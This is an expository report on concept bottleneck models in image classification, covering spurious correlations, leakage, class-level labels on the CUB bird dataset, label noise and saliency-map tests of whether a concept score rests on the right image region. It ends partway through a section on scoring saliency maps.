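# Spurious correlations in concept bottleneck models and their robustness to lighting, framing and object scale

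## Concept bottleneck models and the ways a concept can be wrong

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores a list of concepts people have named in advance, such as "red wing" or "bone spur", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, though systems for recognising faces and animals had used something similar in 2009. In the paper's opening example, a radiologist grades arthritis in a knee x-ray with a model's help. She can check whether the model gave "bone spur" a high score and, if the supposed spur is an artefact of the picture, overwrite the score and see the new grade. Research on these models has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than a hundred works, 50 of them from 2025.

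All of this depends on the "bone spur" score measuring bone spurs. A CBM learns its concepts from a collection of images, and in any collection a concept is correlated with other features. Birds with yellow breasts, for example, belong to certain species, live in certain places, and tend to be photographed in certain light. A score that relies on one of these correlated features can look right until that feature is absent.

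### Two functions, three ways to train them

Write $x$ for an image, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ for the true values of $k$ concepts and $y$ for the class. The concept predictor $g$ turns the image into $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ turns those scores into a class, so the model's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

$f$ receives information about the image only through $g(x)$, hence the name "bottleneck". For yes-or-no concepts, $g$ usually produces one real number per concept (a logit), which a sigmoid function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A threshold, typically 0.5, turns that probability into a yes or no. Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs for which this answer matches the label.

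The design assumes, as Knab and colleagues spell out, that the class $y$ is independent of the image $x$ given the concepts $c$, meaning that the image adds no information about the class once the concepts are known. This is rarely true with a short list of concepts, so a model can predict the class better by encoding extra information in the concept scores.

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concept values, so that $f$ meets predicted scores for the first time at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

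$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors on the class, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model turns into an ordinary classifier with an oddly narrow middle layer. As $\lambda$ grows, the scheme approaches sequential training.

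Joint training also adjusts $g$ to reduce class errors, which shifts the concept scores towards whatever helps predict the class. This improves accuracy. On a task with 200 bird species, the joint model had an error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. A standard classifier trained without concept labels had an error of 17.5%.

The other claimed advantage is correction, called intervention in the literature. A person who disagrees with a concept score replaces it with the true value, and $f$ recomputes the class. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, because its $f$ had been trained on true values. The procedure is clumsier for the birds, where $f$ takes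 logits. Logits have no "true" value to substitute, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th or the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits.

A correction is supposed to give $f$ information only about the concept, such as the shape of the beak, but this can go wrong. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model on the x-rays with a very small $\lambda$, and its error rose slightly when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe how this can happen. The label predictor $f$ learns how to use each score from the values that $g$ produces. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, $f$ learns to use it as evidence of species. When someone then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value describes the beak, but $f$ still uses it as evidence of species.

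### The bird photographs and three variants

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A single crowdworker marked 312 attributes for each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape, with a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and replaced each photograph's marks with the majority vote for its species. This gives every photograph of a species the same labels, which greatly affects what a model can learn from them.

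Three later designs come up again and again. In a concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, each concept gets two vectors computed from the image, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent". The model also computes a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

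$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-.$$

A person corrects the concept by setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0. Random corrections during training, called RandInt, prepare the label predictor for this. The person sees only $\hat{p}_i$, while $f$ receives the whole vector.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) builds CBMs from pretrained image encoders. Each concept is a direction in the encoder's output space, and an image's score for that concept is its projection onto the direction. The direction comes either from a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it, or from the concept's name, using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The classifier needed only 50 pairs of images, which can come from another dataset. A hybrid version adds a path from the encoder to the class prediction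 that bypasses the concepts.

Label-free CBMs do not need human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts, trained a layer whose activations match CLIP's similarity between each image and each concept name, and put a sparse linear label predictor on top. One of their prompts, which they left out for CUB, asked for things commonly seen *around* a class, and this encourages GPT-3 to list background features as concepts. The concept labels also depend on CLIP, which may not reflect the concepts actually present in an individual image, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out.

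### Spurious correlations and image conditions

In statistics, a "spurious correlation" is a correlation between two things when neither causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon accounts for both, so changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and predicts quite well. In machine learning, people mostly use the term informally, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). For auditing a concept score, the useful sense is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold in other scenes. Whether the link is causal matters less for this purpose.

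In a CBM, such a link can occur in either function. The label predictor may rely on a concept that accompanies the class without causing it. For example, swelling can help predict arthritis, and Koh and colleagues accept this kind of link. A link inside $g$, between some cue and the concept itself, is harder to notice because it makes the score's concept name misleading.

Many of these cues are image conditions, meaning properties of the picture that don't affect whether the concept is true. This report focuses on lighting, framing and object scale. A bird's yellow breast is still yellow at dusk or at the edge of the frame. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses the wider term "nuisances" for everything in an image that the concept labels do not cover.

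Let $S_j = g_j(X)$ be the score for concept $j$, $C_j$ its true value and $N$ the image condition. The ideal is

$$P(S_j \mid C_j, N) = P(S_j \mid C_j).$$

One standard for robustness is that, given the true concept, the distribution of scores does not depend on the lighting, crop or scale. Almudévar and colleagues set a stricter one, $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$, where $Z_j$ is the part of the model's representation assigned to concept $j$, $X$ is the image, $C_j$ is the true concept, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It requires that $Z_j$ contain no information about the image beyond the concept, so even a higher score for a deeper yellow would violate this standard.

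One can also state the ideal for a single picture by requiring $g_j(x(n)) = g_j(x(n'))$ for the same bird under two conditions $n$ and $n'$. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) develops this idea as a formal account of "poke it and see what happens" testing. The two versions call for different evidence. Anyone with labelled photographs can compare scores in bright and dark pictures, but the dark ones may also show different birds. A matched pair avoids that problem, but someone has to make it.

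The formula should apply only to images in which the evidence for the concept is still visible, and changes in framing and scale often remove it. A crop can cut the breast out of the picture, and a distant bird may be only twelve pixels wide. The breast is still yellow, but nobody could tell from the image, so the right answer becomes "not visible". A score that stays at 0.97 in such an image is wrong, because it must be based on something other than the breast.

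Ordinary CBMs have no such third answer. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) is motivated by this limitation and attaches an uncertainty to every concept prediction. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tests what happens when the object is hidden. A model trained with the paper's own objective generally became much more uncertain, while the other models tended to remain overconfident that the concept was present. Cropping to zoom in on the object often raised confidence, which need not be an error because a larger bird is easier to see. Confidence may reasonably vary with scale, but a prediction about the breast should not switch between present and absent while the breast is clearly visible.

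### A yellow breast in good light

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 images, 500 of which show a bird with a yellow breast. Of those 500 images, 450 are bright, and of the other 500, 450 are dark. One detector outputs "yellow breast" for every bright image, regardless of the bird. Another uses the breast itself and has a 10% error rate in both bright and dark images.

| Group | Images | Brightness detector correct | Breast detector correct |
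|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, bright | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Yellow, dark | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Not yellow, bright | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Not yellow, dark | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The breast detector and the brightness detector both score 90%. Each misses 50 yellow breasts and raises 50 false alarms, so their precision and recall are also the same. New test images from the same collection would not distinguish them either. A test set with 250 images for each combination of breast color and brightness removes the correlation between the two. On that set, the breast detector still gets 900 images right, but the brightness detector gets 500, which is no better than chance.

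The formula above shows this. For yellow breasts, the brightness detector outputs "yes" with probability 1 in bright pictures and 0 in dark ones, while the breast detector outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 in both.

### Four faults that look alike

The simplest error is a wrong concept score, as when a bird's breast is visibly yellow but the model predicts that it is not. Too little training or a bad label may cause this error without any misleading cue.

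A correct score based on the wrong cue is harder to detect. Such a score lacks grounding, meaning that it doesn't depend on the visual evidence a person would use for that concept. (Knab and colleagues instead use "concept grounding" to mean how a model detects its concepts.) In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score, for bird images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. They add that such maps may be ill-suited to CBMs, so these results suggest poor grounding but don't prove it.

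Leakage is information in the concept scores or the internal representation beyond what the named concepts express. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by removing every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and training a model on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so they held no information about whether a digit was odd or even, and a label predictor using them should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. Training was sequential, so the odd-or-even task did not influence the concept scores. The predictor did better than chance because a probability also reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and those distances reveal a good deal about which digit it is.

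Joint training makes leakage worse. When Margeloiu and colleagues gave a joint model only one concept for the knee x-rays, its typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while a predictor given the *true* value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. In a CEM, the vectors can carry extra information that the visible scores don't show. Saralajew and colleagues found a CEM with 76.9% accuracy on bird species, where a linear classifier reached only 69.7% from the visible scores but 75.0% from the vectors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the concept directions of a post-hoc CBM with meaningless random ones, and the model could still reach high task accuracy. Some leakage may be harmless, or even necessary when the concept list is too short for the task, but it means that good class predictions don't show that the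 concepts are correct.

Leakage and poor grounding often occur together, but they are different problems. Suppose that in some collection every bird with a yellow breast also has a black cap, and no other bird does. A yes-or-no detector for yellow breasts that looks only at the cap would reveal nothing beyond the concept, and on that collection it would satisfy even the strict formula of Almudévar and colleagues. It would still be poorly grounded, because it uses the cap rather than the breast.

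The last of the four is loss of image information. Enough darkness or noise removes the colour from a picture, and no detector can then recover it. The remedy is to take a better photograph or report the concept as "not visible". Lost information does not always explain strange scores on a damaged image, though. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* that under severe image damage the encoder's output lost some information, but the main change came later, in how the model ranked its concepts.

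Concept accuracy cannot distinguish these problems, because it records only whether a thresholded score agrees with a label. A wrong score for a visible breast and one for a breast that is no longer visible each count as one error. A correct score based on the wrong cue isn't counted as an error as long as the cue still matches the label, and Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to models that have learned spurious correlations. Concept accuracy can also miss leakage when scores vary without crossing the threshold. If yellow breasts score 0.95 in bright pictures and 0.70 in dark ones, every answer is a correct "yes", but the scores still give $f$ information about the lighting.

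Average concept accuracy also overstates how well a model predicts concepts. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent concept labels on CUB at about 1 to 9, so a predictor that always answers "absent" is right about 90% of the time. They also found that two models with similar task and concept accuracy could respond quite differently to corrections. On the x-rays, replacing a small neural network with a linear label predictor made corrections less effective but left both accuracies about the same, and the researchers could not explain why.

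## Checking what the concept labels can teach

Concept accuracy measures how often a model's predictions match the labels, so a high score means little until someone has checked the labels. It makes sense to start an audit with them also because most of the checks are easy, requiring only a table of labels and a sample of photographs. If two concepts have the same value in every training image, or if the species alone determines every concept, the model cannot learn from the data which visual feature a concept name refers to.

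### One list of answers per species

CUB's usual labels are class-level, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 values. Each species' list is unique, so a model can take a shortcut by recognising the species and looking up its list. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a model would score 100% on concepts whenever it got the species right, without using the beak, wing or tail.

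Some arithmetic shows how hard this is to detect. The CEM in their audit had 76.9% species accuracy and 94.9% concept accuracy. Suppose a pure lookup model named the right species equally often, and that its wrong guesses shared 78% of their labels with the right species. Its concept accuracy would be

$$0.769 + 0.231 \times 0.78 \approx 0.949,$$

the same as the CEM's. Most labels are "absent" and models tend to confuse similar birds, so 78% is not much to ask. This doesn't prove that the CEM works by lookup, but its concept accuracy can't rule it out. Another of their measurements makes lookup more likely. They compared the CEM's yes-or-no answers for each photograph with all 200 lists, and the nearest list differed from the answers in only about 4 of 112 places on average. A human annotator's marks differ from the list for the bird's own species in about 20.

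That figure of 20 comes from comparing the class-level labels with CUB's instance-level labels, which one crowdworker made for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to labels the crowdworker was fully certain about discards nearly half of the pairs and raises agreement to only about 84%, so crowdworkers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreements. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the crowdworker marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". A majority vote produces such disagreements whenever a species varies, for instance when only the males or only the adults have a certain colour.

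Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a predictor relying on the evidence in each photograph would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that a much higher score must come from recognising the species. They are probably right about a score of 95%, but 82% isn't a firm limit. A crowdworker's mistake also counts as a disagreement with the class-level label, and voting over many photographs removes many of these mistakes from the class-level labels. A model that judged colours more reliably than one crowdworker could therefore score above 82% without recognising the species.

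Saralajew and colleagues also tested each model on the kind of label it had not been trained on. A CBM trained on class-level labels matched those labels on 94.6% of pairs and the instance-level labels on 81.1%. A CBM trained on instance-level labels matched those labels on 80.0% of pairs and the class-level labels on 84.1%. They count this as evidence in favour of instance-level training. But the second model may still have relied partly on the species, which would explain why its predictions were closer to the species' typical features than to the features marked for the actual photograph.

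Agreement figures from different studies are often not comparable, because the result depends on which pairs one counts. In an invented example, a species list marks 20 of 100 pairs as "present". An annotator marks 14 of those 20 as "present", along with 12 that the list marks as "absent". The two sources agree on 82 of the 100 pairs, mostly shared absences. Of the 32 pairs that at least one source marks as "present", they agree on 14, or 44%. Only the second figure is of much use for judging whether the "present" labels can be trusted.

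### What the true concepts reveal about the species

How well could anyone identify the species from the concepts alone? Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the instance-level marks and no image. The best one, a small neural network, named the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, where guessing would give 0.5%. A linear model and a set of decision trees did slightly worse, so the limit seems to lie in the marks and not in the choice of classifier. (Class-level labels would be useless for this test, because each list identifies its species.)

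For comparison, a linear classifier reached 69.0% using only the concept scores of a standard CBM trained on class-level labels. It still reached 57.2% when the CBM was trained on instance-level labels. The concept scores therefore contain considerable information about the species that the annotators' labels do not. Some of this information may be legitimate, because a score can reflect how curved a beak is while the label records only yes or no, and because the annotators made mistakes. For this reason, Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference band. A model's accuracy can be well above the band for legitimate reasons, but an auditor should find out where the extra accuracy comes from.

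### Parts that the photograph doesn't show

Pose, framing and resolution hide parts of the bird, but a class-level label stays the same whether or not the part is visible. In one of the audit's examples, nobody could see the leg colour in the photograph, although the label is "present". Wing and tail concepts are hidden particularly often and have particularly low agreement.

Hidden parts belong to the smaller group of disagreements, in which the class-level label is "present" but the annotator didn't see the concept. This group makes up roughly 6 in every 100 pairs. Only a minority of labels are "present", so the rate of disagreement among those labels is higher.

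Instance-level labels can have the same fault. In another photograph from the audit, only the bird's head is visible, yet the annotator marked concepts for the body and tail, perhaps because they knew what such birds look like.

The standard training procedure for CBMs and CEMs can also hide parts of the bird. It takes a random crop of each photograph, which sometimes cuts off part of the bird, and leaves the labels unchanged. If the crop removes a white tail, the training loss still penalises the model for predicting "no white tail", so the model's best strategy is to infer the tail from the rest of the bird. This gives a reason to expect trouble with framing, but it is an argument from the labels and the procedure. Saralajew and colleagues did not measure how the scores change with different crops.

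### Concepts that always occur together

Accurate labels are not enough if two concepts never occur apart. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, studied this with pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the hand they make in Three Card Poker. There were three versions of the dataset, with 10,000 pictures each and no labelling errors:

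- In the random version, the three cards came from the full pack by chance.
- In the poker version, every type of hand was equally common, so some cards occurred together more often than others.
- In the class-level version, each of six types of hand always consisted of the same three cards, with 11 different cards in all.

Concept accuracy was above 99.9% on every version and highest, at 99.99%, on the class-level version. The researchers used saliency maps to estimate how much of each score came from the named card. In the random and poker versions, the named card mostly accounted for 70–80% of the positive contribution from the three cards. In the class-level version, the share was low for most concepts. For example, the two of hearts and the four of hearts occurred only in the straight flush and always together, so a model could detect either card from the other without error.

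The four of clubs was an exception. It occurred in two hands, with different other cards in each, and the model learned to use the card itself. But this variety wasn't always enough, since the five of diamonds occurred in three hands, and in one of them its score came largely from the five of clubs next to it.

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays with labels such as "fracture" and "edema" that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. To imitate class-level labels, they kept only x-rays with one combination of three, four or five findings. Models trained on these subsets used nearly the same region of the x-ray for every finding that was present. The model trained on the full collection used different regions for different findings, often the ones radiologists had outlined.

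The x-ray evidence is weaker than the card evidence. Even for the model trained on the full collection, less than 40% of the positive contribution fell inside the radiologists' outlines, and for "lung opacity" the class-level models did better. The subsets were also much smaller than the full collection (one had 636 images), so size as well as lack of variety may have contributed to the difference. Every version of the card dataset had the same number of pictures.

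Real concepts are seldom perfectly correlated, so it matters how much correlation a model can tolerate. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher generated images containing two to four of six solid shapes and varied how often a torus and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared together. They tested every model on images without the correlation. Accuracy for the torus never dropped, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere only 43.1% of the time, because it had learned to recognise the torus, which was easier, and used it to predict both shapes.

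The number of counterexamples helps explain the threshold. If each shape appears in half of the images and the correlation between them is 0.9, 5% of the images contain only one of the two shapes. That is 500 images in a training set of 10,000, but only 100 in a set a fifth that size.

A correlation between two concepts can also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders were uncorrelated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the model did not learn when it could use cones to detect cubes. Training a separate model for each concept restored accuracy on cylinders to about 99% but did not improve it on cubes.

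None of this appeared on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlation as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the test set for each pair of concepts, and comparing accuracy on images where both are present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one is present. For strongly correlated pairs in CUB, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast, accuracy was lower on images with only one of the two. In a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images of both kinds to compare. Where counterexamples are lacking, the labels could not have taught the model to tell the two concepts apart.

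Giving more weight to the counterexamples during training helps somewhat. With a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. Weighting can't help when there are no counterexamples.

An auditor can use the same count for a concept and an image condition, such as "yellow breast" against bright and dark photographs, or against birds that appear large or small in the frame. The experiments above varied only which concepts occurred together, so the threshold of 0.9 may not carry over to lighting or scale.

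### How well a concept can do without its own evidence

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a formula for how accurately one could predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, say "yellow belly". It has $s$ cues, each of them a known concept taking a particular value, such as "yellow breast: present". Each cue occurs in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images. When a cue occurs, the value it suggests for "yellow belly" is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. Then, according to their theorem, there is a predictor that uses only the known concepts and has an error rate $\varepsilon$ of at most

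$$\varepsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs the predictor. It goes through the cues in order, gives the answer suggested by the first one that occurs, and answers "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ covers images where a cue occurs and misleads. The term $(1-\beta)^s$ covers images with no cue at all. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $s = 10$, the bound is

$$0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078.$$

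So a model could predict "yellow belly" with at least 92% accuracy from ten fairly common and reliable cues, without using the belly. With three cues, the lower bound is only 39%, which is little cause for concern.

The theorem's proof relies on two assumptions that its statement does not make explicit. It multiplies the probabilities that each cue is missing, which is valid only if the cues are independent, and it assumes that a cue is just as reliable when the earlier ones are missing. Bird attributes are far from independent, because a yellow breast, yellow throat and yellow underparts tend to occur on the same birds. In the extreme case where the ten cues are copies of one another, they are all missing from 70% of images. If half of the birds in those images have a yellow belly, no predictor based on the cues can get its error below $0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.365$. The figure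 of 0.078 is best read as the error that ten different cues could achieve.

Where the bound holds, a shortcut exists, but the trained model may not use it. The model might still learn to detect the belly itself, particularly if the belly is easy to see and the cues are not. The theorem helps identify which concepts to test, but only tests on the model can show whether it uses the shortcut.

Raman and colleagues also trained models on between 25% and 100% of the combinations of concept values in a dataset. For each concept, they searched for images with the same true value but very different scores, and averaged the largest differences. On this measure, 0 means the other contents of the image made no difference. The differences shrank as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, the average was 0.06 on synthetic images of triangles and squares, and 0.14 on both CUB and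 COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

This agrees with the playing card results, but removing combinations also removed the images that showed them, so the models trained on less variety also had less data. With class-level labels on CUB, removing a combination removes whole species. The experiment supports collecting more varied images, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from variety alone.

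### Wrong labels

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of labelling mistakes by randomly flipping each concept label with a fixed probability and changing class labels at the same rate. With 40% noise, species accuracy on CUB fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Noise in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as noise in both concept and class labels.

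Average concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, which gave little warning of the damage because the losses were very uneven. About 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than the average, and at 40% noise the model was right about these only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the class prediction were all in this vulnerable group. Even when every concept was set by hand to its true value, species accuracy was only 53.1%, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels.

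Random flips are a crude imitation of real mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* compares the two on synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes. The paper reports 98% concept accuracy for a label-free CBM whose training labels contained 25% random errors. When the labels came from CLIP instead, concept accuracy was 56%. The argument is that errors do no harm if they are unrelated to the features the encoder detects. In symbols, the condition is

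$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\,a(x)\big] = 0,$$

where $\tilde{c}(x)$ is the label used in training, $c^*(x)$ the true value and $a(x)$ the encoder's output. A labeller that answers "boat" whenever there is water violates the condition, and the model learns to detect water.

Noise of 25% was harmless here, whereas Park and colleagues found that noise did serious damage. The number of images may partly explain the difference. Random flips pull the average label towards the middle. At 25% noise, the average is 0.75 for a present concept and 0.25 for an absent one, which a threshold of 0.5 still separates easily. At 40%, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and telling them apart takes many more images. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. This can't be the whole explanation, because species accuracy on CUB had already dropped to 50.4% at 20% noise. Still, the contrast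 suggests that relying on random errors to average out is safe only for large datasets with simple concepts.

### Labels and concepts from foundation models

Many recent CBMs get their labels from large pretrained models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from three of these models with the datasets' own annotations. The three are CLIP, LLaVA, which answers questions about images, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes. The table gives precision (how often a given answer was correct) and then recall (the share of true cases the model found), averaged over concepts.

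| Labeller | Birds (CUB) | Celebrity faces | Synthetic 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

Grounding DINO labelled birds very well but simple coloured objects poorly. Debole and colleagues doubt that colours and shapes themselves were the problem. They suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the model's training data. If so, a labeller's accuracy on one collection of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and a change of lighting or image style might also affect it.

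A CBM can predict classes well even when its concept labels are bad. On the synthetic objects, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 on classes but 0.31 on concepts, while a CBM with human labels scored 0.99 on both. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in the 112 CUB concepts for each species. Its answers matched the human labels 21.8% of the time, yet a CBM trained on them reached 68.5% species accuracy, compared with 74.3% for human labels. This is expected if the CBM uses the concepts as a lookup table, since even a wrong list can identify a species if no other species has the same list.

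In the extreme case, a post-hoc CBM uses random concept directions, so each "concept score" is an arbitrary weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. The paper on post-hoc CBMs reports that accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose with the number of random scores. It also reports that bottlenecks with real concept names were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

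The reason is simple algebra. Suppose an encoder describes an image by two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two scores with random weights are $2a_1 + a_2 = 7$ and $a_1 - a_2 = 2$. Anyone who knows the weights can solve for $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$. In general, if the encoder's outputs vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random scores are almost always enough to recover them. The label predictor can therefore use the scores to classify the image as if there were no bottleneck.

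To show this, the researchers replaced the trained label predictor with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. On the synthetic shapes, the class accuracy of a model with labels from Grounding DINO fell from 100% to 4%, close to the 3% or so expected from guessing. Its concept scores contained the information needed to predict the class, but did not encode it as the concepts they were named after.

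Even correct labels can produce unreliable concept directions if they come from a different kind of picture. Directions learned from pictures in which several objects shared a concept were always right on such pictures, but right only 70% of the time on pictures of a single object. The scene's composition had changed, but the concept still meant the same thing. To warn of such errors without concept labels for the new pictures, the paper proposes training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily the classifier separated them, the larger the concept errors tended to be, with a correlation above 0.9.

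### A checklist for the labels

1. Find out who or what produced each label, and whether it describes the image or the class.
2. Look at a sample of images *after* the training crop and resizing. For each "present" label, record whether the evidence is visible, and keep "not visible" separate from "absent".
3. Calculate agreement between label sources for "present" labels on their own, concept by concept.
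4. For each pair of concepts, count the images that contain only one of the two. Do the same for each concept against lighting, framing and object size. An empty cell means that the labels can't teach the difference.
5. Train a simple classifier to predict the class from image-level concept labels alone, and keep its accuracy as a reference for the finished model.
6. If a model supplied the labels, check a sample by hand and see whether the mistakes cluster in certain scenes, classes or lighting.
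7. If the concept examples come from another collection, test how easily a classifier can tell its images from the ones the model will have to classify.

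## Testing which part of the image a concept score depends on

Shortcuts in a trained model are easiest to test for when a concept appears in a specific part of the image. The evidence for "yellow breast" is on the bird's breast, so changes there should affect the score, while changes to the head, tail or branch should not. A score has locality if it depends only on the image region that shows the concept.

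The tests differ in how much they prove. A saliency map estimates which parts of the image a score depends on, without changing the image. Other tests change part of the image and measure the effect on the score. The most demanding approach is to build a model in which each score can depend on only a small patch of the image.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient $\partial g_j / \partial x_a$, which is how fast score $j$ changes when pixel $a$ changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $b$, moves in small steps to the real image $x$, and adds up each pixel's effect along the way:

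$$\text{IG}_a(x) = (x_a - b_a)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_a}\,dt.$$

These values add up to $g_j(x) - g_j(b)$ over all pixels, so the map divides the whole difference in the score among them.

Margeloiu and colleagues used all three methods in the 2021 study whose "wing pattern" map covered the whole bird. None of the methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". This was true of both a joint and an independent model, so the class errors that shape $g$ in joint training can't fully explain the result. Both models were trained on class-level labels, which a model can predict by recognising the species. Furby and colleagues' playing-card experiments also suggest that the labels contribute, because the maps mostly fell on the right card when the cards appeared in varied combinations.

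A saliency map is weak evidence by itself, partly because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2018 that some popular methods produce maps that are insensitive to the model being explained. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of tasks confounded those experiments, so some of the conclusions may not hold. They don't offer a better check, though, and say that evaluating maps other than by eye remains a fundamental challenge. An auditor also doesn't know which cue to look for, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that explanations may not reveal a spurious correlation in that case.

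A map also shows only the location that a score depends on. If a "yellow breast" score responds to how brightly the breast is lit, the map will still highlight the breast and look correct.

### Scoring the maps

A few striking maps might be unrepresentative, so Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a concept's map peaks near the body part the concept names. They used Grad-CAM++, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's internal features, and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around each map's highest point. A map counts as a hit if the box contains the named body part. The final score is the hit rate for each concept, averaged over concepts.

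Ordinary CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2% on CUB, depending on which of eight pretrained networks they used. These scores are close to chance. The box covers 16% of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for such networks, so a randomly placed peak would score up to about 16%.

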